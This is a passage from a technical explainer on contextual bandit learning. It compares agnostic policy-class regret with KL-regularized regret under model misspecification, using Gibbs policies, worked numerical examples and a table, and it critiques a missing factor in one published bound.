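If Π contains only the policies "always article 1" and "always article 2", the best policy in Π earns 0.40 per round. Over a million rounds, an agnostic learner has regret of order 1,200 against that policy. Its regret against the truly best article is at least 150,000, because it loses 0.15 per round even if it finds the best policy in Π immediately. The regret bound doesn't include this loss because the benchmark policy incurs it too.

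Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe misspecification as specific to algorithms that rely on a regression oracle or a model class. An agnostic algorithm avoids misspecification in that sense, but its policy class can still be too limited. In this example, adding the two policies that show different articles to the two types removes the loss of 150,000 and raises the bound to only about 1,700.

A class of policies can also contain the best policy even when no reward model in F is accurate. In the step-function example, no straight line fits the reward of action 1, but the best policy switches actions only at x = 0.5. If Π contains all policies that switch at a multiple of 0.001, it has about 2,000 members, including the best one. An agnostic learner's regret against the best action is then of order 3,900 over a million rounds, while always taking action 1 would give a regret of 250,000. Importance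 weighting corrects for the one-sided data that misled LinUCB and FALCON+ here.

More generally, Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that any class of value functions can be turned into a policy class of the same size by taking the greedy policy for each function. If F has uniform error ε, one of these policies loses at most 2ε per round, so an agnostic learner's ordinary regret is at most of order

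√(KT log|F|) + 2εT.

The error term has no factor of √K. With 100 actions, ε = 0.05 and a million rounds, it is 100,000, compared with 500,000 for SquareCB's ε√K·T, ignoring constants. This is consistent with the lower bound from the hidden reward, because that bound is of order ε√d·T only when there are about as many actions as rounds, and √(KT) is then already as large as T. SquareCB, however, requires only regression, and its guarantee also holds when contexts don't come from a fixed distribution.

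The agnostic approach becomes much harder when each episode involves a sequence of decisions. Li shows that with K actions and H steps per episode, some policy classes require on the order of K^H samples in the worst case. For two actions and 20 steps, K^H is about a million.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The other benchmark changes the objective itself. The learner has a reference policy π_ref, which gives every action a positive probability, and the value of a policy π is

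J(π) = E[ μ(x, a) − (1/η) log( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) ],

where π chooses the action a. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. A small η means a strong penalty. (This η is unrelated to the share of random rounds in Epsilon-FALCON.) KL-regularized regret is the sum over rounds of J(π\*) − J(πₜ), where π\* maximizes J over all policies and πₜ is the learner's policy in round t.

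Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study this objective partly because such penalties are common in fine-tuning language models. The maximizer has a simple form, known as a Gibbs policy:

π\*(a|x) is proportional to π_ref(a|x) · exp(η μ(x, a)).

For two actions with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the optimal KL-regularized policy takes the better action 55% of the time.

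### Why a reward error costs only its square

Suppose the learner uses the Gibbs policy π_f of a model f instead of π\*. For a fixed context, let

V(f) = (1/η) log Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(η f(a)).

This is the highest regularized value that any policy could achieve if f were the true reward function. The derivative of V with respect to f(a) is π_f(a), the probability of taking action a. Substituting the Gibbs policy into J shows that the learner's loss is

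V(μ) − V(f) − Σₐ π_f(a)(μ(a) − f(a)).

The last two terms are the linear approximation to V around f, so the loss is the error of that approximation. The first-order terms in f − μ cancel, and by Taylor's theorem the remainder is η/2 times the variance of f(a) − μ(a) under the Gibbs policy for some reward function between f and μ. If f is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the loss is therefore at most ηε²/2 per round.

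In the example, a model that predicts 0.55 and 0.45 is wrong by 0.05 at both actions. Its Gibbs policy takes the better action 52.5% of the time instead of 55%, for a regularized loss of 0.00124, just under the bound of 0.00125. The bound doesn't apply to a learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction. That learner switches actions abruptly when the predictions cross, which can lower its expected reward by as much as 2ε at once.

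Noise also adds less to KL-regularized regret than to ordinary regret. After t rounds, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√t. Ordinary regret sums these errors, which gives √T, while KL-regularized regret sums their squares, which gives log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of order ηD log(|F|T) under realizability, where D is a version of the eluder dimension.

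### The bound for a misspecified model

Hong and colleagues extend this result to a model with uniform error ε. Their algorithm fits a function by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus ε itself, and draws an action from the Gibbs policy for these optimistic rewards. The stated regret is of order

ηD log(|F|T/δ) + ηε²T,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For ε = 0.05, T = 100,000 and η = 1, the misspecification term is of order 250. An unregularized cost of εT would be 5,000. Even that is mild, since the optimal bound of Foster and colleagues for linear models has the term ε√d·T, which is about 22,000 for 20 features.

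However, the proof leaves out a factor. To allow for misspecification, the learner must consider functions whose total squared difference on the past data is as large as some λ, which is at least of order ε²T. Hong and colleagues bound the sum of the squared remaining uncertainties by a constant times D. In the standard lemma, as in *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* (2022), the bound is also proportional to λ. This factor is needed even for a single action whose reward is an unknown constant between 0 and 1, because the uncertainty stays at 1 for the first λ observations and the squares add up to at least λ.

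With this factor, the argument gives a misspecification term of order ηDε²T, up to logarithms. For D = 20, the term increases from 250 to 5,000, which is still less than 22,000. The factor does not affect a learner that already knows the best function, which still loses at most ηε²/2.

Strong regularization may make it possible to avoid the factor D. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyze a learner that uses the Gibbs policy of its least-squares fit without any bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give to the same action differ by at most a factor of e^(2η), so data from one policy are informative about all the others. Under realizability, the regret is of order

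η e^(2η) · log T · log(|F|T/δ),

with no eluder dimension. The same reasoning suggests a misspecification term of order ηe^(2η)ε²T, or about 1,800 in the example, but Wang and colleagues prove only the realizable case. The factor e^(2η) is 7.4 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 5, so optimism gives the better bound when the penalty is weak.

The misspecification term is linear in T whichever factor applies. The algorithm of Hong and colleagues needs to know ε to compute its bonus. They suggest running copies with different guesses of ε under a master algorithm, but don't bound the extra regret from choosing among the copies. Their analysis assumes noise without heavy tails, and they cite recent work suggesting that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors.

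### The regularized optimum and the best action

A policy with zero KL-regularized regret can still have linear ordinary regret, because the regularized optimum sometimes takes worse actions. The table below shows this for the two actions with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and lists the per-round misspecification term ηε² for ε = 0.05.

| η | Probability of the better action under π\* | Ordinary regret of π\* per round | ηε² |
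|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.090 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 0.0036 | 0.05 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 0.25 |

At η = 1, the regularized optimum π\* has an ordinary regret of about 9,000 over 100,000 rounds, which is more than the 5,000 by which the smaller error term seemed to reduce regret. Weakening the penalty brings π\* closer to the best action but increases the regret from model error, which reaches ε per round at η = 1/ε = 20.

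For K actions and a uniform reference policy, the Gibbs policy of the best function in F has ordinary regret of at most (log K)/η + ηε²/2 per round. Setting η = √(2 log K)/ε minimizes this bound, giving ε√(2 log K), which is again proportional to ε instead of ε².
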